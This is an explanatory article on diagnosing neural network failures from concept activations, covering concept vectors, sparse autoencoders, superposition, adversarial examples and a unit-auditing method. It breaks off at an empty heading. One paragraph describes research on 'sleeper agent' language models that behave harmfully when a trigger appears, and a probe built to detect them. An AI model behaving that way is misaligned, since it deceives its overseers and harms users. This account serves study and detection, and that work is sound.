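# Diagnosing neural network failures from unstable or ambiguous concept activations

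## What is a concept activation, and when is it unstable or ambiguous?

A concept activation is a number, taken from inside a neural network, that measures how strongly the network responds to a concept in its input, such as horns in a photograph or a Bible verse in a text. Researchers look at these numbers because they can seldom tell from a network's output why an answer is wrong. Some activations rise for two unrelated things, some rise for something that isn't in the input, and some change when someone only rewords the question. Researchers treat this behavior as a symptom and try to establish which failures it accompanies and whether it causes them.

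"Concept" is a loose term. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts. Examples include "a dog" and "words of praise". A concept may also be something for which people have no word, although the survey acknowledges that most research keeps to concepts that people readily understand. A failure that involves an unnamed concept is therefore harder to diagnose from the start.

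### Three ways to read a concept from a layer

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit (a neuron, or in many image networks a channel). A typical unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming number by a weight learned in training, adding the products, and applying a simple rule that often just replaces negative values with zero. The whole list is the layer's activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A language model has a separate activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word).

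From here on, we use the example of a small, invented network that sorts photographs into two classes, wildlife and construction, and has a layer of four units. A photograph of a crane (the bird) in a marsh gives this layer the activation vector (0.2, 0, 3.1, 1.4). A photograph of a tower crane gives it (0, 2.2, 2.9, 0.1). The third unit responds about equally to both, so we call it the crane unit.

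The most direct way to measure a concept activation is to read the activation of one unit. According to Barez and colleagues, a unit for "blue" would have to have a large positive activation wherever the word "blue" appears, stay close to zero elsewhere, and shift the output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value by hand. Whether we treat the crane unit as a bird unit or a machinery unit, it does not stay close to zero elsewhere.

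Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed reading a concept from all the units of a layer together. The user collects examples with the concept and examples without it (30 images from a search engine were enough for some of their experiments), records the activation vectors that both sets produce, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. Such a classifier draws a flat boundary through the space of activations. The concept vector **v** stands at right angles to the boundary and points to the side where the concept is. For a new input with activation vector **a**, the concept activation is

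$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v} + b = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_mv_m + b,$$

where *m* is the number of units and the intercept *b* is a constant that sets where the boundary lies. A positive result puts the input on the side of the concept. Suppose that in the invented network the examples are photographs of birds, the counterexamples are photographs of building sites, and the classifier arrives at **v** = (0, −0.6, 0, 0.8) with *b* = 0. The marsh photograph then scores 1.12 and the tower crane −1.24. The crane unit gets a weight of zero, since it does nothing to separate the two groups. Real classifiers are less tidy: Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put their usual accuracy at 80 to 95%, so some inputs land on the wrong side.

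A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second, shallow network that researchers train on the stored activation vectors of the first, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. In the notation of Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, it works in two steps:

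$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, with *n* numbers. The encoder weights *W*<sub>enc</sub> and offsets **b**<sub>enc</sub> turn it into a much longer list of *m* numbers, for instance 32 times as long, and σ is a rule such as the one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list **z** holds the concept activations, one for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The decoder weights *W*<sub>dec</sub> and offsets **b**<sub>dec</sub> then rebuild the original vector, and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, so the SAE in effect rewrites the activation vector as so much of this direction plus so much of that one. (Barez and colleagues use "feature" more widely, for any structure in activation space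 that goes with a concept; below it always means an entry in an SAE's dictionary, which some papers call a latent.)

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activation vectors:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the rebuilt vector. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of all the feature activations and multiplies the sum by λ, a number that the researcher chooses. A large λ penalises activations heavily, so only a few features are active on any one input. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) illustrates this with an SAE that has a single feature. If the true value and λ are both 1, the SAE minimises (1 − *z*)² + *z*, which is lowest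 at *z* = 1/2, even though *z* = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. Later designs avoid this shrinkage, but in the plain version a feature's activation tends to understate how strongly the concept is present.

In the invented network, suppose that an SAE has a bird feature with the direction (0, 0, 0.9, 0.44) and a machinery feature with the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). On the marsh photograph, only the bird feature is active, at 3.4, and it reconstructs the vector as (0, 0, 3.06, 1.50), which is close to the original. On the tower crane, only the machinery feature is active, at 3.6. Both directions have a large third entry, so the crane unit responds to both kinds of crane. People (or language models) name a feature by looking through the inputs on which it is most active and describing what these have in common, so the name is a guess based on examples.

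### What a concept does to the output

None of the three readings shows what the network does with the concept. Sawant and Krejčí compare a linear classifier on a hidden layer to a thermometer, because it detects information that the network may not use. Researchers intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that information.

To ablate a unit or feature, researchers remove it while the network is running and compare the output with the original. They usually set its activation to zero, though some substitute its average over a dataset or its value on a different input. If the marsh photograph has a wildlife score of 4.0, and the score drops to 3.1 when the crane unit is set to zero, the unit's effect on this photograph is 0.9.

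Steering raises or lowers a concept activation before the rest of the computation runs. With a concept vector **v**, it replaces the activation vector **a** with **a** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. Adding 2**v** to the tower crane's activation vector raises its reading on the bird vector from −1.24 to 0.76. If the network now classifies the photograph as wildlife, the direction has some influence on the output. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can also work by unintended routes, because changing the activation vector along one direction may disturb several concepts at once.

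Ablating every unit in turn takes one run of the network for each, which is slow when there are millions. Attribution replaces the experiment with an estimate. The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is a slope, the amount by which the output rises for a tiny rise in that unit's activation, and one backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all units together. In its basic form,

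$$\text{attribution of unit } i = a_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i},$$

with *a<sub>i</sub>* for the unit's activation and *y* for the output score. If the slope for the crane unit is 0.5, its attribution is 3.1 × 0.5 = 1.55, well above the 0.9 that ablation measured. The formula assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down from 3.1 to zero, and here it does not. Attribution is good for drawing up a shortlist, which ablation then has to check.

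Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to concept vectors. For each image in a class, they compute the slope of the class score in the direction **v**. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of these images for which the slope is positive. A score near 1 means that moving along **v** raises the class score for almost every image in the class, and a score of 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

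### Four conditions that look alike

People use words such as "ambiguous", "mixed" and "unstable" for several different situations. In one of them, a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, as the crane unit does. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a real example from ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, in which neuron 1929 in the next-to-last layer responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Concept vectors can also have several meanings. Nicolson and colleagues describe a vector labelled "striped" that also encodes "red", so using it to measure the network's sensitivity to stripes also measures sensitivity to red.

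Whether a unit has one meaning or several depends partly on how finely we divide concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, suspected that many supposedly polysemantic units in language models respond to a word form. They compared activations for the same word in different senses ("bank" the lender, "bank" the riverside) with activations for different words in the same sense. Across nine models and 407 words, activations overlapped more when the words matched than when the meanings did. So a language model unit that responds to both the bird and the machine called "crane" may represent only the word. In an image classifier, a shared visual feature, such as a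 long thin shape against the sky, could similarly make one unit respond to both.

Unlike polysemanticity, which is a property of a unit across inputs, ambiguity arises on a particular input when the pattern of activations fits several rival readings. In a photograph of a bird perched on the arm of a tower crane, for example, the bird feature might be active at 2.0 and the machinery feature at 2.1, even if each feature has a single meaning. The concept vector from before, fitted on birds against building sites, gives about −0.05, almost exactly on the boundary. Kim and colleagues call a vector relative when it is fitted with one concept as the examples and a rival concept as the counterexamples, and they use such vectors for fine distinctions such as brown hair against black hair. However, a photograph of an empty beach may also score near zero because neither concept is present, so separate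 readings for the two concepts are needed to distinguish "both" from "neither". Ambiguity also doesn't necessarily mean that the network has made an error. Both features should be active if the picture contains a bird and a tower crane, but if it contains only a bird, the machinery feature has misfired.

An unstable activation shows itself only when one compares inputs. Mirror the marsh photograph, and suppose that the crane unit falls from 3.1 to 0.8 although the bird is still there and still a bird. Nicolson and colleagues produced something close to this with synthetic images: concept vectors that read higher for striped objects on one side of the picture than on the other. The activation may also hold steady while its effect changes. Raising the crane unit might push photographs from a nature reserve towards wildlife and photographs from a harbour towards construction, and an engineer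 who had tested only the reserve would expect the wrong thing at the harbour. For effects, Barez and colleagues propose a consistency score. It takes the effect *s* of an ablation on several rewordings of the same text and computes

$$1 - \frac{\text{variance of } s}{\text{average of } s^2},$$

then averages the result over texts. Identical effects give 1, and effects that cancel out give 0. The same sum works for altered photographs: if the ablation effect of the crane unit is 0.9 on the original and 0.3 on the mirrored version, the score is 0.8. All of this presupposes that the inputs ought to be alike, which somebody has to decide. Mirroring is harmless for a picture of a crane and ruinous for a picture of a road sign.

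Finally, refitting the measuring tool can change the reading even when the network and the input stay the same. This affects concept vectors and SAEs but not single units, which are part of the network and need no fitting. Fitting a concept vector usually requires a random draw of counterexamples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that a TCAV score may be 0.7 with one draw and 0.5 with the next, so the same concept may appear to favour the class in one case and have no consistent effect in the other. SAEs depend on their random starting point, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers retrain from a different one. An engineer who compares an old SAE with a new one may therefore find the bird feature missing, even though the network has not changed.

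### Predicting a failure, describing it, causing it

Suppose the invented network makes many mistakes, and an engineer notices high readings on the crane unit in several of them. She could conclude that a high reading predicts failure, that it shows what the failures have in common, or that the unit causes them. Each conclusion is stronger than the one before it and needs additional evidence.

The standard measure of how well a score predicts failures is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. For example, a network might get two of five photographs wrong, with crane-unit readings of 3.4 and 2.0, and three right, with readings of 2.6, 1.1 and 0.3. The failure at 3.4 outranks all three successes and the failure at 2.0 outranks two of them, so five of the six pairs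 are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With so few cases, the figure is too imprecise to be of much use, because swapping the order of one pair changes it by 1/6. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare failures are, so if the network gets only one photograph in a thousand wrong, a score with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. The engineer needs to test the crane unit on many photographs that she didn't use to choose it. She should also compare it with warnings that are easier to compute, especially the network's own confidence in its answer.

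A score can predict a behaviour extremely well while explaining very little about it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. The experimenters built a detector direction from a few pairs of prompts that need not relate to the trigger or the harm. For example, a pair could ask whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The detector's AUROC exceeded 0.99. The experimenters attributed this to inputs with and without the trigger lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. The direction therefore works very well as an alarm, but its success is poor evidence that it has any special role in the behaviour.

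An error slice is a group of inputs that share some property and on which the model does unusually badly. Describing what the failures have in common defines such a slice. The engineer might propose "birds on or near building machinery". She then collects new photographs that fit the description, choosing them without looking at the crane unit's activation, and compares error rates. If the network gets 30% of these wrong and 5% of the rest, the description is worth keeping. Other people should also agree on which photographs it covers.

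Names inferred from activations badly need this check. Ait Hou and Hwa looked up a feature in a public SAE for the language model GPT-2 that was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The feature was active on 47.5% of their inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". A failure report that relied on the label would have been meaningless. Even an accurate description can mislead about causes, because the photographs with birds on machinery may also be the ones taken at dusk. Construction machinery may also be a spurious concept for the network, one that occurs with the construction class in the training photographs without defining it, but the slice alone does not establish that.

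Testing the causal claim requires intervening on the crane unit. If the claim is right, ablating the unit should correct a good share of the mistakes, and steering it upwards should produce the same mistake on photographs that the network used to get right. Barez and colleagues add two safeguards: comparing the results with those from ablating randomly chosen parts of the same size, and checking behaviour that the intervention should not affect. If removing the crane unit corrects forty mistakes but spoils three hundred correct answers, the test mainly shows that the network depends on the unit.

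An ablation experiment by Ait Hou and Hwa shows how much the comparison with random units matters. In GPT-2, they identified units that respond to only one of a word's two senses, replaced their activations with averages, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a language model predicts a text less well. Ablating the units for the second sense had a clear and specific effect, raising perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the units for the first sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense, but ablating the same number of random units lowered it by 0.64, a larger change.

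A failed ablation is harder to interpret than a successful one because networks often hold spare copies of a mechanism. Sawant and Krejčí describe this in induction heads, components of language models that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. When researchers remove the strongest induction head, weaker ones can take over immediately with almost no loss of accuracy. If the invented network keeps making its mistakes without the crane unit, that unit may not be the cause, or another unit may have taken over its role.

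## Why would a unit with several meanings lead a network into error?

The crane unit in the invented network responds to both birds and machinery, but the network can still classify the picture correctly because later layers receive all four units, and the other three usually distinguish the two kinds of crane. Errors can occur when the other units don't provide enough information to do this. Sometimes the directions of several concepts lie so close together that two concepts in the input produce a false reading on a third. Sometimes a unit has a strong connection to one class and raises that class's score whichever of its meanings activated it.

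### Five concepts in two dimensions

A layer with *m* units can hold at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more than *m* concepts, so some pairs of their directions can't be at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Full-sized networks also have more concepts than units. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from a layer of 512 units.

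Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be the strength at which concept *i* is present in the input, and **v**<sub>*i*</sub> its direction, with length 1. If the activation vector **a** is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength, then the reading on concept *j* is

$$\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{a} = c_j + \sum_{i\neq j} c_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i).$$

The first term is the true strength of the concept. The sum is interference, to which every other concept in the input contributes according to its strength and its overlap with concept *j*. At right angles the overlap is zero and the sum vanishes. In the invented network, the bird and machinery directions overlap by 0.72, so a plain reading of the tower crane photograph along the bird direction gives 2.65, with no bird in the picture. (An SAE's encoder has separate weights and can correct for some of this, which is why the bird feature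 stayed inactive on that photograph.)

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates the overlap with five concepts that share two units. The best arrangement spaces the concepts 72 degrees apart around a circle, like the corners of a pentagon, and some of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learned this arrangement without anyone imposing it. If the concepts are labelled A to E in order around the circle, neighbours such as A and B overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and concepts two steps apart, such as A and C, overlap by cos 144° = −0.81.

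Suppose now that an input contains B and E, the two neighbours of A, each at strength 1, and nothing else. The readings are:

- on A, which is absent: 0 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62
- on B, which is present: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19
- on E, which is present: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19
- on C and D, which are absent: 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.50

A threshold of 0.5 for calling a concept present gets all three concepts wrong, since A counts as present and both B and E count as absent. A more sophisticated way of reading the layer wouldn't help, because the activation vector for B and E together is identical to the vector for A alone at strength 0.62. If later layers receive only these two units, they receive the same two numbers in both cases.

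### Why the error is usually rare

The same two units work well on most inputs. A single concept at strength 1 produces a reading of at most 0.31 for any other concept, safely below the threshold. When two neighbours such as A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads 1.31 and the other three read below zero. Among inputs with at most two concepts, all at strength 1, only the five pairs that lie two steps apart cause errors. If each concept occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, such a pair occurs with no other concept present in about one in 2,000 inputs. If each occurs in one input out of five, the rate is about one in ten. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most concepts are absent from most inputs.

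Training can lead a unit to take on several meanings because sharing the unit can produce less error than using it for one concept. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of storing two concepts in a single unit, when each is present with probability *p*. If the unit represents one concept perfectly and ignores the other, the average squared error is *p*. If it instead goes up for one concept and down for the other, it fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the unit's activation is zero. The average squared error is then 2*p*². With *p* = 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 rather than 0.01, which is fifty times smaller. Sharing gives the lower error whenever *p* is below one half.

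Gorton and Lewis (2025) describe another defence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can learn a negative offset that pushes small false readings below zero, and the usual rule for negative values then sets them to zero. The threshold of 0.5 in the example has the same effect. The offset can't be very large, though, because it also lowers the true readings.

Which combinations of concepts can still cause errors depends on the training data. Stevinson and colleagues found that small networks had less freedom in arranging their directions when the inputs were more strongly correlated. They explain this by a tendency for concepts that often occur together to end up where they interfere little. Interference then mainly affects combinations that were rare or absent in training. A bird perched on a tower crane could plausibly be one. Shi and colleagues caution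 that the outcome also depends on the training objective, and that correlated concepts sometimes move closer together because they help to reconstruct each other.

A unit can also have several meanings without any interference. If two concepts lie at right angles, one along each of two units, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both concepts. The directions still don't overlap, so each concept can be read cleanly. Shi and colleagues use this example to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, and note that polysemantic units also form in networks with spare capacity. To trace an error to the crane unit's two meanings, an engineer would therefore also have to show that the directions overlap or that a later connection treats the two meanings as one.

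### Pictures that exploit a double meaning

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such connections before the theory was developed. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of image positions where it was most active, then searched for the logical formula over human labels that best fitted those positions, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The fit is the number of positions that both the unit and the formula pick out, divided by the number that at least one of them picks out. The average fit rose from 0.059 with one label per unit to 0.099 with up to ten, so even long formulas described the units loosely. After inspecting 128 units by hand, they judged that 69% had learned something coherent and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

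They then computed, for each unit, the whole network's accuracy on inputs where that unit was active. Accuracy was higher for units whose formulas fit better, with a correlation of 0.31. In a second network, which decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was lower for units whose formulas fit better, with a correlation of −0.60. Mu and Andreas attribute the reversal to the concepts used in the formulas. Words and parts of speech are too simple to solve this task, so a unit that closely matches such concepts is probably following a shallow cue. For instance, one unit responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and made the network more likely to answer "contradiction".

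The vision result only modestly supports the idea that mixed units cause mistakes. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and the fit measures how well the available labels describe a unit, not how polysemantic it is. For example, one unit detected vertical rails, but there was no label for them, so it got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The language result shows that a unit with one clear meaning can do just as much damage if that meaning is a spurious concept.

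The inputs that Mu and Andreas made by hand from their formulas are more telling. One unit with a strong connection to the class "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit responded to water that isn't blue and supported the class "swimming hole", and making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". In the sentence task, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and, as expected, the network classified this as contradicting a sentence about three women preparing a meal.

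The igloo and water errors look alike but probably have different origins. Water also changed the answer to "grotto" in several other networks trained on the same scenes, which suggests a bias in the photographs. The igloo fooled only the network whose units had been examined, as we would expect if that network happened to use the same unit for igloos and clean rooms. An ambiguous word such as "keys" might cause a similar error when a network processes a sentence. But a few hand-made examples aren't enough to estimate how often a formula predicts a mistake. The results also depended on the size of the pasted object, and if it was too small, the network gave its original answer.

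*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) listed polysemantic units as a hazard, both because people are more likely to misdescribe them and because attackers can exploit them. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how often such attacks succeed. CLIP places images and texts in one shared space and classifies a picture by choosing the class name whose text lies closest. Ablating a single unit reveals little, because many units carry the same information. The paper therefore calculated what each unit adds to the output through the later attention layers, which move information between parts of the image. For any one unit, this contribution mattered in fewer than 2% of images and pointed in roughly a single direction of the shared space. Words have positions in that space too, so the direction can be written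 as a weighted sum of words. For one unit, the words with the largest weights were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet".

A unit that represents both yachts and cars suggests a way to make a network mistake a ship for a car. For each pair of classes, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 100 units most relevant to the difference between the two class names. They then collected the 25 words that these units tied most strongly to the wrong class, excluding its synonyms. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined some of these words with the right class, and an image generator turned them into 100 pictures. They removed any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one, and ran the procedure three times. For comparison, they repeated it with 100 random units, with words chosen only for their closeness to the class difference in CLIP's space, and with word lists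 based on the effect of replacing a unit's activation with its average. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 100, that CLIP assigned to the wrong class.

| True class → wrong class | Random units | Closest words | Replacement by average | Chosen units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
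| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The chosen units beat the random ones on every pair, with an average of about 10 pictures fooling the model compared with fewer than 1. This is good evidence that the double meanings help predict where CLIP will fail. For birds and frogs, the advantage over the closest words is too small to rely on, given how much the three runs varied. Even on dogs and deer, more than three quarters of the pictures didn't fool the model. The authors suggest that one reason is that units depend on each other, so a unit that would have pushed towards the wrong class may stay inactive when another is active. The comparison doesn't include ablating the chosen units on the misclassified pictures, so it is stronger evidence that the units predict failures than that they cause them.

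### From rare combinations to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the network's answer. The pictures of ships and igloos are similar but cruder, since anyone can see the added object. Several researchers now argue that interference also explains adversarial examples.

Real layers have far more than two dimensions, so their concepts can overlap much less than those in the plane. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the lowest possible value of the largest overlap between any two directions, and for 1,000 directions in 512 dimensions it is only 0.03. In a well-arranged layer of that size, it would take many concepts to produce the false reading that B and E produce in the plane. If 500 concepts each overlap with A by 0.03, then raising every one of them by 0.07 adds about 0.002 apiece to the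 reading on A, and 1.05 in total. (Where an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers the concept instead.) Ordinary inputs rarely line up 500 small contributions in this way, and the network's learned negative offset is adequate for them, but an attacker can line up the contributions deliberately by following the gradient. Gorton and Lewis add that the false readings at one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can use the same method again.

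The evidence is strong in toy networks, where researchers know every concept and its direction. Shi and colleagues report that Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to at most a tenth of the average input's size and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 concepts into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each concept occurred, from always to one input in ten, because rarer concepts lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of concepts stored per unit, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks built from the known directions. When they instead made the networks more robust through adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs into the training data, the number of concepts per unit fell.

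Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted the attacks themselves. Their toy networks receive evidence for a number of classes, compress it into fewer units, and must say which class has the most evidence. To make such a network answer *t* instead of *s*, the most efficient change to the evidence for class *i* is proportional to

$$\mathbf{v}_i\cdot(\mathbf{v}_t-\mathbf{v}_s),$$

provided that the network stores and reads each class along the same direction, as theirs nearly did. The pentagon shows what this means. To turn A into B, the formula prescribes −0.69 for A, +0.69 for B, +1.12 for C, −1.12 for E and nothing for D. Most of the effort goes into C and E, which have no part in the question. An input with A at 0.8, B at 0.2 and C at 0.4 already does it: the score is 0.54 for A and 0.57 for B, although the evidence for A is twice as strong as for anything else. To a person who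 knew nothing about the overlaps, the change in C would look like noise.

Attacks found by a standard gradient method closely matched this formula. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random changes scored zero. The account also explains why an attack made for one network often works on another. Separately trained networks arranged their directions differently when the training inputs were uncorrelated, and 5% of attacks carried over, but 98% did when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Finally, in a network with as many units as classes, where no directions had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. In such a network, a change large enough to alter the answer also alters which class actually has the most evidence.

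### How much it explains in deep networks

Nobody has the full list of concepts in a trained image classifier, so a direct test is impossible. Stevinson and colleagues instead treated the classes as the concepts, since the weights that lead to each class score give that class's direction. They trained vision transformers, a standard type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the overlaps between class directions with how far the attack pushed towards or away from every class except the original and the one that replaced it. In one case, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

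On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 units and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. This trend matches the theory's prediction. However, in the network with the highest correlation, the narrow layer had reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the wider version. Two units also leave little room for disagreement, because any attack then amounts to a shift described by two numbers, which determine its effect on all ten classes.

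The wider networks are more informative for diagnosing an ordinary classifier. In networks without a narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and tends to confine activations to fewer dimensions. The correlation was 0.79 under the strongest setting, where activations effectively used 6 dimensions, and 0.14 under the weakest, where they used 29. Yet Shi and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 networks were about equally easy to attack at every width of the narrow layer. Overlap between class directions therefore seems to shape the attacks when activations use few dimensions, but it can't be the main reason networks that use more are vulnerable. Interference among concepts in earlier layers might be the main reason, but this experiment didn't measure it.

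Stevinson and colleagues show experimentally that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they leave open whether it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. In a network with ample capacity, that weakness may be something other than superposition, such as reliance on faint patterns that predict the class in ordinary images but disappear when the image is slightly disturbed.

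Gorton and Lewis make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. For deep networks, their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. SAEs with a fixed number of active features reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a strong, many-step attack, but only to 128 under a simpler one-step attack. A monitor that relied on the count in that stage would therefore miss the simpler attack.

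Shi and colleagues object that reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly, and that nobody has ruled out other reasons why robust networks might be easier to reconstruct. They point to Bereska and colleagues (2025), who instead calculated an effective number of features from how evenly activation is spread over the SAE's dictionary. By that measure, adversarial training reduced the number of features on hard tasks or in small networks, but increased it on easy tasks in networks with ample capacity. Either at least one of the two measures doesn't track superposition accurately, or the effect of robustness on superposition depends on the task.

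Even a reliable drop in superposition after adversarial training would have more than one explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong concepts and 70 weak ones, whose values were 30 times smaller, so a slight disturbance could wipe them out. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak concepts at every level of sparsity tested, including two levels at which ordinary training kept all 100. Superposition therefore fell because the networks discarded fragile concepts. This result fits the superposition account, since the discarded concepts also interfered more, but it fits equally well with the older view that fragile concepts are themselves the weakness and superposition merely accompanies them.

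Researchers could separate these explanations by reducing the overlap in a full-sized network, while keeping its width, concepts and accuracy the same, and then attacking it. The toy network with no successful attacks doesn't provide this test, because it avoided overlap by having as many units as classes. Shi and colleagues found no method that reduces superposition without also reducing what the network can do.

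## How can an audit of single units reveal an image classifier's mistakes?

An engineer can start repairing a classifier without knowing whether superposition caused its errors. She can go through the units, work out what each one responds to, and decide whether that concept should count towards the classes it supports. Mu and Andreas did part of this by hand for 128 units. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated most of the work. Their paper, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025 (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025).

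### From image patches to a suspicious unit

SemanticLens runs a large set of images through the classifier and keeps the images that most activate each unit. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 30 images per unit are enough. With the full pictures, a unit that responds to horns would look like one that responds to whole oxen, so the method traces the unit's activation back to the pixels and crops away the margins that contributed almost nothing.

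A vision-language model such as CLIP then turns each patch into a vector in its shared space of images and texts. The average of these vectors represents the unit:

$$\mathbf{u}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{p}_i,$$

where **p**<sub>*i*</sub> is the vector of patch *i* and *n* the number of patches. Averaging suppresses whatever appears in the background of only one or two patches.

The same model turns descriptions such as "curved horns" into vectors **t**. The alignment of unit *k* with a description is

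$$\cos(\mathbf{u}_k,\mathbf{t}) - \cos(\mathbf{u}_k,\mathbf{t}_0),$$

where **t**<sub>0</sub> is the vector of an empty caption. Without the subtraction, any caption would match any picture to some degree. The auditor writes one list of valid concepts for the class and one of spurious concepts, and each unit gets its highest alignment with either list. A high spurious alignment makes the unit suspect. If a unit aligns with nothing on either list, a person has to look at its patches.

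Finally, the audit weights each unit by its relevance to the class. Relevance is a form of attribution that divides the class score among the units, working backwards layer by layer. Dreyer and colleagues record the largest share that a unit receives on any test image. This removes units that the class never uses, but it can also give a high weight to a unit that mattered for only one image.

Averaging has a cost when a unit has two meanings. Suppose that half of the crane unit's patches show birds and half show machinery, and that the average directions of the two groups have a cosine similarity of 0.2. The text "bird" has a similarity of 0.30 with the bird group and 0.10 with the machinery group, and the empty caption has 0.20 with both. On the bird patches alone, "bird" would get an alignment of 0.10. The sum of the two directions has a length of 1.55, so on all the patches together it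 gets

$$\frac{0.30+0.10}{1.55}-\frac{0.20+0.20}{1.55}=0.$$

If the figures for "machinery" mirror these, the unit matches neither label, although a person would recognise both groups at once.

### Scoring how clear a unit is

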